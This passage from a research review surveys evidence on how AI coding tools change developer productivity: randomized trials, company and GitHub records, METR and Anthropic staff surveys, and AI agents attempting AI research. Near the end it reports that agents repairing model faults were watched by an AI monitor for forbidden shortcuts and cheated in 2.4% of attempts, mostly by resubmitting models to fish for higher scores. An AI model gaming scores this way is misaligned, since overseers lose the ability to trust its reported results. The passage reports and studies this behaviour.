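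TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing data. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall time saving would be about 20%. This estimate depends strongly on what the missing work was like, which the submitted tasks can't show. A few missing tasks that AI makes ten times faster would raise the true figure well above 20%.

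### Designs for the next trials

The follow-up exposed a flaw in METR's plan to use such trials as an early warning of AI research automation. As developers find AI more useful, it becomes harder to recruit people who will work without it. METR expects the problem to grow as AI improves, and its update lists several alternatives.

One option is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly pay developers more. Developers who wouldn't give up AI for months may agree to do so for a few days, though a short study can't show how their work changes as they learn to use a new tool.

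Another option is to give everyone the same task, as in the web server and Google trials. This prevents developers from withholding the tasks that suit AI best, but also from working on problems they know from their own projects. The researchers would have to choose tasks that represent real work, and the earlier trials suggest this choice can greatly affect the result.

METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, since half of them would have to give up AI entirely. It would also make the estimate less precise, because a few unusually fast programmers in one group can look like an effect of AI. Having each person do some tasks with AI and some without avoids this problem, since their general speed affects both sides of the comparison equally.

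The remaining options do not require anyone to stop using AI. METR plans to continue testing AI agents working alone, improve its surveys and study records of how developers use AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which record what a developer asked for and what the agent did. Transcripts include the tasks that developers would refuse to do by hand, but they do not show how long those tasks would have taken without AI, so researchers have to estimate that time.

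## Records from companies and code repositories

METR's follow-up had problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers who study records of past work avoid this because they don't have to ask anyone to give up AI. The records also cover many more people, and some show what happened to code after a developer wrote it. But developers usually chose when to start using AI, so researchers have to estimate what those developers would have produced without it.

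### Finding an effect without random assignment

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be badly misleading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters at one software company were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted AI. Comparing the same developers before and after adoption removes such lasting differences, but their output might have risen anyway, for example because of a deadline or a reorganisation.

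Many studies therefore combine the two comparisons. Suppose a developer opened 10 pull requests a month before starting to use AI and 15 afterwards, while colleagues without AI went from 10 to 12 over the same period. Subtracting the colleagues' increase of two from the developer's increase of five gives an estimated effect of three pull requests a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the developer would otherwise have followed the same trend as the colleagues. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the developer adopted AI, but not whether they would have kept matching without it.

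It is also getting harder to find developers who don't use AI to compare with those who do. A 2025 report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, cited by He and colleagues, put adoption of AI tools at 90%. Someone who seems not to use AI today may also be using it privately, so *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier.

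*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates what adopters would have produced without the tools. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how the adopters' output had moved, over the previous 15 months, with the output of ten groups of Microsoft staff who had never used the tools.

When people start using AI in different months, researchers can compare those who have started with those who haven't yet. This staggered design can underestimate later adopters' gains if the comparison group includes earlier adopters whose gains are still growing. Some newer methods avoid this by using only people who haven't started yet as the comparison. For the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated average gain ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

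None of these methods fully accounts for developers who adopt AI because their work is about to change. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, describe a developer who decides to write an application in Rust, a programming language she doesn't know, and installs Claude Code to help. Her work in Rust starts in the month she adopts the tool, but she chose the project before adopting it. In their sample of 5,346 developers, the average number of languages used per month rose by 2.5 from 0.9 at adoption. Quispe and Xu do not claim that Claude Code caused the whole increase.

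Demirer and colleagues tested for a similar problem by applying their method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who started using Docker saved about 23% more changes to their code in the long run. Docker may have made them more productive, or they may have adopted it at the start of a busy period. The same method gave a 109% increase for AI agents that work alongside a developer, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that result.

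### From lines of code to releases

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it. Developers save related code changes together in a commit, then put one or more commits into a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the project's code. After the merge, they may publish a release, which people may or may not use.

Demirer and colleagues followed most of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. They studied autocomplete in 2022 and two later generations of tools in 2025: interactive agents, which work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents, which can complete a task and open a pull request alone. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

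| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The drop from lines to commits may mean little, because agents tend to write wordier code. The drop from commits to releases is harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that remains in later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate with a model that AI output is a poor substitute for this work, so producing more code does little to offset a shortage of people to review it.

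Like METR's estimates, the 180% is an average of percentage changes, so it can be much larger than the growth in total commits. It probably is larger here, because less active developers had bigger percentage gains. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter.

The release figure also covers fewer people, 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption. The calculation therefore missed any first releases that AI helped people publish. The researchers found the same shrinking pattern among developers with different levels of activity, so the smaller sample probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

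Autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, so they add nothing to the 30% increase in releases. Excluding them from the commit figure too makes the comparison fairer, but the gap is still wide, with commits up about 145%. Some releases may also have come after the study's 30 weeks, since the effect on releases built up gradually.

### From releases to users

Even a new release is worth little if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues examined both the number of new apps and their use on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, more slowly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four.

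A larger share of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether the apps were worse than earlier ones or people needed more time to discover them. This evidence is weaker than their evidence on developers, because it compares whole marketplaces over time and doesn't identify which apps developers built with AI.

App store data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could be where much of the benefit lies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the functions with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money this saved or whether the replacements worked well. Purchased software's share of US investment rose over the period the paper covers,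 so any move away from buying software has not yet shown up in national spending.

### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

Microsoft's records don't track code after it is merged, but they show exactly which engineers used the tools and when. In early 2026 the company expanded access to two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed engineers who had already been merging code regularly and who started using either tool in the week of 5 January.

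Through the end of April, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than the model predicted they would have without the tools, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers pretended the rollout had happened three months earlier. The model then estimated a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, as expected if the method works.

The 24% gain is similar to the 26% in the earlier randomized trials at three companies, but those trials compared Copilot's autocomplete with no Copilot. Microsoft's engineers already had autocomplete, chat and an agent in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools. The total effect of AI on their output may therefore be larger.

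The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. This comparison removes differences in skill between engineers, but the tools may not have caused the increase. An engineer with many easy changes to make has more reasons to use the tools and also merges more pull requests. The researchers therefore treat this result as an association.

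Surprisingly, Copilot CLI users gained about 25% in weeks when they used the tool, compared with 11% for Claude Code users. Engineers may have chosen the tools for different kinds of work, and Microsoft may have adapted its own tool to its own systems. The researchers work for Microsoft and acknowledge that this may have influenced their study.

### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers, none of whom worked there, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

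Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing over the following months.

AI may not account for all of the doubling. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that AI raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. This method may also remove some of AI's effect, because better models reached nearly everyone at about the same time. The raw figure of 2.09 may include changes unrelated to AI, so the true effect could well lie between the two.

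It is also unclear why the gains grew. He and colleagues found that output rose as developers used AI more, but they could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that better models explain the growth. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gains shrank for several months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If practice were the main cause, the gains should have grown more steadily.

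The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their pull requests into smaller ones. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. Developers worked on slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes and new features increased in number faster than pull requests overall, so the extra work was not mostly routine maintenance. However, the researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title and could not measure how much each change achieved. The longer pull requests might also just contain wordier code.

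AI raised output by about 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could easily be due to chance. This fits the 2025 trial, in which AI slowed down experts on large, mature projects. But the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew by about 70% over the same period, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

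### The review bottleneck

When AI helps people write code faster, reviewers have more to read. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a week and can review 120. If AI doubles the number opened to 200, the team has 80 more each week than it can review.

- The reviewers can still handle only 120, so merged work rises by 20% instead of 100%.
- The other 80 join a queue, which grows by 80 every week.
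- After ten weeks, 800 pull requests are waiting. A new one at the back of the queue will wait nearly seven weeks.

Better coding tools would only lengthen this queue. To merge more code, the team needs more reviewers, faster reviews or a way for some changes to skip human review.

The company with the doubling target seems at first to be a counterexample. Its volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. If the reviewers had already been fully occupied and had kept their old pace, they could have handled only about half of the new volume. But the share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

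A steady merge rate doesn't rule out a queue, because a pull request that waits a month still counts as merged. Waiting times are a better test. At the worst point in 2025, nine out of ten merged pull requests took less than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. Delays at the company grew, but they never approached the seven-week wait in the example.

It avoided one mostly by changing how it reviewed code:

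| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |

Although the percentages fell, the amount of human review rose because there were so many more pull requests. The number of pull requests with written human comments grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The number of reviewers therefore limited careful review, much as expected from the queue example, but the company could merge more code because a growing share of it skipped careful review.

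Pull requests that received written human comments remained slow. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the increase in volume. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Other records also suggest that reviewers are under pressure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer and they completed only 21% more tasks. These figures don't show that AI caused the differences, because teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other ways.

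*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In a typical quarter, AI-written pull requests were about eight percentage points less likely than others to get a formal human review. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, including on code with no sign of AI use. They may have been paying less attention, though wordier code would also lower this rate.

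Automated review could remove the bottleneck if it were as good as careful human review, but researchers have only begun to test this. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

### Code quality and fading gains

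Less human review at the company with the doubling target did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging AI-written code, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs.

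These measures mainly detect problems that developers notice and fix quickly, and can miss code that works but will be hard to change later. He and colleagues also point out that common measures of software delivery, including DORA's, rest on the assumption that people write the code. A company that relies on them may not notice that its staff understand less of its software.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found evidence of slower damage in open-source projects by comparing those that adopted coding agents with similar ones that had not. After adoption, complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39%. Warnings from software that looks for likely faults without running the code rose by about 18%.

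Some of the increase may have had other causes. In projects that had used AI code editors before, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison projects may not have been a perfect match.

The effect of agents on speed depended on whether a project had used AI before. The 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use made 36% more commits on average after adopting agents, and their output stayed higher for at least six months. The 117 projects that had already used AI editors gained only 3% on average. Their commits rose at first, then fell to about 35% below the expected level by the sixth month. That late decline is uncertain because this group was much smaller and had only 73 comparison projects.

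Murphy-Hill and colleagues discuss an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, which found that the initial gain had disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft, the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Microsoft's engineers had used AI in their editors for years, so earlier AI use does not always prevent gains from agents.

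Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different results. The tools of 2026 are better than those in the Cursor study, and that study measured whole projects instead of individual developers. If a project's most enthusiastic developers adopt a tool first and less enthusiastic ones follow, the project's average gain can fall even though no developer's own gain has shrunk. Neither explanation is proven, and Microsoft's data cover only four months, which is too short a period to show a slow decline.

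### Where the gains shrink

In most of these records, gains get smaller at later stages. The table compares stages within each study, which is safer than comparing one company's merged code with another group's releases.

| Study | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, projects new to AI | Lines added: +77% | Commits: +36% |
| He and colleagues | Lines changed: 2.2 times as many | Pull requests opened: 1.8 times as many |
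| He and colleagues, all engineers | Pull requests opened: 2.42 times as many | Pull requests merged: 2.31 times as many |
| Demirer and colleagues, autonomous agents | Commits: +34% | Pull requests: +72% |
| Demirer and colleagues, all tools | Commits: +180% | Releases: +30% |

Autonomous agents are the clearest exception. They raised pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves. A tool that takes over a later stage can therefore raise output there without people having to process the extra code. Automated review may have had a similar effect at the company with the doubling target, where merged pull requests rose almost as much as opened ones.

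The large drop between commits and releases comes from a single study of public projects. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, and He and colleagues had no access to the company's release records, so the extra code at these two companies may have led to many more features for customers, or most of the gain may have disappeared after the merge.

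## What developers and researchers report about themselves

Company records show how many pull requests people merged, but rarely how valuable the work was. The people who did the work may have some idea, and asking them takes little effort. METR turned to questionnaires after its second trial had problems, hoping careful wording could limit the errors in people's estimates.

### METR's survey of technical workers

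Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. METR recruited them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each.

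One question was about speed: how long would the respondent's tasks have taken without AI? Three others were about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In shortened form, they were:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people just like you but without AI, how many would it have to hire?
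- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

An answer of two months, two people or half the value means an uplift of 2x, or twice as much value as without AI.

The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years, and the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

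### Speed uplift and value uplift

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in one hour. Building it by hand would have taken her ten hours, so the speed uplift is 10x. But the dashboard helps the project only as much as two hours of her ordinary work. Without AI, she would have spent the hour on ordinary work instead of building the dashboard, so the value uplift is 2x.

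If AI makes no difference to the other seven hours of her working day, the two measures give very different results for the whole day:

- **Speed.** Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 7 + 10 = 17 hours instead of eight, an uplift of about 2.1x.
- **Value.** The day's work is worth 7 + 2 = 9 ordinary hours instead of eight, an uplift of about 1.1x.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. Kwa (2026) lists some examples from METR, including building a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely redoing a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

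Speed uplift also depends on which tasks people count. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still splits the day equally, daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

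- The old set of tasks took eight hours and now takes six, an uplift of 1.33x.
- The new set takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 1.5x.

The value uplift should lie between these two numbers. The old set leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. With the new set, the extra pull requests are counted at the full time they would have taken by hand, although the engineer did not think they were worth that much time. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, an uplift of 1.41x.

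The range widens when AI helps much more with some tasks than others. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 1.67x on the old tasks, 3x on the new tasks and 2.24x in value. A respondent could therefore correctly report a speed uplift of 3x and a value uplift of 2.24x. METR was surprised that its survey did not show a larger gap between the two.

This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and plan their time accordingly, but the developers in the 2025 trial did not know. People may also build dashboards for fun, in which case an hour with AI could be worth less than an hour of ordinary work.

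Estimates that do not rely on memory can have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions to estimate that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's true uplift, partly because people choose different tasks when they have AI.

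### How far to trust the answers

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed completed the survey. Those who did may have had unusual views about AI or thought about it more than most, so the medians may not apply to developers in general. Respondents who used AI more tended to report larger gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for people's tendency to overestimate, or corrected too much. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff's answers were closer to the truth, which would mean the other groups' answers were too high.

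METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed an uplift of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It was confident that the two whose published work it could see had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. The last two had given too little information to judge. These cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent, and exaggeration by a few people at the top hardly changes a median.

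People who reported a large gain on one value question tended to do so on the others, which is some reason to trust the answers. METR removed only ten of the original 359 respondents for serious inconsistencies, although about two-thirds gave at least one suspect answer. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to an impossible total. Answers to the questions about months and fractions of value also differed noticeably, though METR had designed the two questions to give matching results.

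The moderate agreement suggests that people were not answering at random, but they could still be wrong, since someone who overestimates in one answer may do the same in the other.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR considers this weak evidence, because an AI model estimated the salaries and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employees also do not receive most of the value of their work, so their willingness to pay may be a poor guide to that value.

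Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, taking 119 minutes for every 80 they believed they had spent. If METR's respondents overestimated by the same factor, a reported uplift of 2x would be an actual uplift of about 1.3x, and a reported 1.4x would be a slight slowdown. This is only an illustration, because the size of the error may have changed with newer tools. Developers can also underestimate their gains, as Copilot users did in the web server trial.

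### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its employees several times. The earliest survey in the table appears in Anthropic (2025), and the latest in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figures for the survey of 16 people come from a company report quoted in a reader's comment on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported uplift |
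|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Average 1.5x, with 1.2x recalled for a year earlier |
| Early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 people | Median 2x, average about 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 130 members of research teams | Median about 4x |

Better models may explain much of the increase, but the surveys had different respondents, and 16 people are too few for a reliable average. Staff were also assessing their employer's main product. The 2025 questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged harsh answers.

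METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. This would inflate the result by counting the dashboard as ten hours of work instead of two. In the August 2025 survey, staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI, and gave interactive dashboards as one example.

Anthropic's March 2026 survey seems designed to avoid this problem, since it asked about output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". If respondents had counted only tasks they would have done anyway, the result would, by METR's reasoning, understate the value uplift. But they could still have counted extra work within those projects, such as a dashboard they would not have built without AI. METR's explanation is a guess about how people read the question, and nobody has published a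 test of it.

The 4x is closer to the 3x speed uplift in METR's survey than to the value uplift of 1.4x to 2x, which fits METR's suspicion. However, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the public could use at the time, so they may simply have gained more.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for first publishing the 4x figure without the question employees were asked. Taken literally, a 4x uplift could mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The author thinks this very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure is about 1.55x. Kwa's central estimate, based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce, is about 2.5x from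 coding agents alone.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat below 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It has also seen staff change their answers after discussing them. In a separate survey, described in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, one of 18 people said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model.

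Its staff also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. The company investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Why studies of productivity disagree

Surveys and experiments can disagree even when both are accurate, because they often use "productivity" to mean different things. Suppose AI leaves a developer's time per task unchanged, but doubles the lines of code she writes and makes her work less tiring. A study that measures time per task could report no effect, one that counts lines could report a doubling, and a third could report that developers feel more productive.

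Wittig and colleagues found 187 measures in their review, which shows how common this problem is. A typical paper used only about five, so two papers on the same tool may have few measures in common.

Studies differ even in how they measure time. Some researchers timed tasks directly, while others asked developers to estimate a percentage saving, rate their agreement with a statement or describe their experience in an interview. In the papers that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, half the measures of time relied on participants' impressions. Studies of code review may measure the time until a colleague approves a change or until someone merges it, which can be much later.

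AI also looks more helpful in results based on people's perceptions than in objective results. Wittig and colleagues classified 71% of the 90 perception-based results as positive and 7% as negative. Of the 77 objective results, they classified 55% as positive and 14% as negative. Several results could come from the same paper, and the studies covered different tasks and people, so these percentages do not show how much any one group overestimated AI's benefits.

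Some questions make it hard to report harm. One statement in these surveys was "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Developers who were slowed down by AI would disagree, but so would developers who saw no effect, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart.

### What surveys can be used for

An error like the one in the 2025 trial is large enough to turn a loss into an apparent gain, so a reported uplift of 1.2x or 1.3x is poor evidence that AI helps at all. Larger reported gains are harder to attribute to such an error, but they still do not reliably measure how much faster a company's research is going. A researcher may produce twice as much and then wait for computing time or a colleague's decision. METR notes that even an accurate measure of individual value would leave out changes in how an organisation works and any research that AI does alone.

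Surveys are more useful for finding out how people's work has changed. The estimate that 27% of AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise would be hard to get from company records, which do not show what people would have done without AI. Surveys can also cover unreleased models, about which outsiders have little other evidence.

Changes over time are easier to interpret if the same people answer the same question repeatedly. METR's figure of 1.3x for March 2025 was not collected this way, because respondents estimated it from memory a year later, when they were used to better tools. METR hopes to survey the same participants again and compare their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report then. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the value of other people's work more objectively than employees judge their own. To measure how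 much people value AI tools, METR suggests asking how much money they would accept to give up the tools for a month, then actually taking the tools away from some of them at random.

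## AI systems at work on AI research

AI systems can now beat skilled people at some research tasks that a program can score. But when AI agents tried to answer two open research questions in 2026, experts rejected both of the resulting papers. AI companies report that their systems do a growing share of their research work, but it is much less clear how much this has sped up the research.

### The tasks that make up AI research

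Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its descriptions of research jobs are too vague to show which parts of AI research a machine could do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six stages. The table gives an example task from each stage and shows whether a program could score it.

| Stage | Example | Could a program score it? |
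|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose a question, or give up on a project | No |
| Design | Plan an experiment that would answer the question | Rarely, and only after someone has chosen a measure of success |
| Build | Write training code or put together a dataset | Mostly, by testing and timing the code |
| Run | Keep a training run going and fix it when it fails | Mostly, by whether the run finishes and how long it takes |
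| Analyse | Work out whether a result is real and what caused it | Partly: software can repeat an experiment, but not tell whether it was the right experiment |
| Communicate | Write up the findings | Partly: software can check the length and format, but not the argument |

Even where a score exists, a person usually had to choose it. Once a researcher decides that a training program is too slow, software can time every attempt to speed it up, but the researcher can't learn from those timings whether slow training was holding the project back.

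Epoch AI warns that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. An AI system that can train a small model may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once with no clear test of success.

### Research tasks with a score

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early comparison of AI agents and human experts on research engineering. One of its seven problems was to speed up a language model's training program without changing the result. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick early gains but benefited less than the experts from extra time.

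Newer models do much better on this kind of problem. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

| Who optimised the code | Speedup | Time for a run that used to take an hour |
|---|---|---|
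| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3x | 20 minutes |
| Skilled person, after four to eight hours | About 4x | 15 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52x | 69 seconds |

Anthropic cautions that these speedups depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they are not speedups of real training. Engineers have probably already removed the most obvious waste from the code that trains Anthropic's largest models. The human figure covers one working day at most, so it doesn't show what a person could achieve in a week.

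Anthropic's agents have also worked on a larger scored problem, whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is 0% if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% in about a week. The agents scored 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. If the weak supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, the humans' score would put the strong model at 64.6% and the agents' score would put it at 79.4%.

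Anthropic describes the project as open-ended because the agents designed every experiment themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups this line of work with the machine-scored tasks because a program could measure success. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more for comparing research with contests. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always received feedback on whether an idea had worked. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

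### Agents that repair faults in other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten known faults in language models. These included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. They repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours:

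1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper.
2. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent uses the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. Software runs the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result.

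The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The software then takes the geometric mean of the improvements across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Improvements of 90%, 30% and 0%, for example, have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing one version of a fault and ignoring the rest.

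The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

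The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their ideas after every result, while the people submitted theirs without ever seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck contributes to it. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by two points, the top score would still be about five points too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI.

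More surprisingly, in 30 further runs, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When a score is available every half hour, a good starting idea may not help much, because the agents soon find out what works anyway.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

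In one experiment that came close to real AI development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could replace the rest of that training.

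### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents would do without a score to guide them. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the main question of each. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a prediction model relies on.

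The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the unpublished papers then reviewed the result. The agent couldn't look up their findings, which were not yet public.

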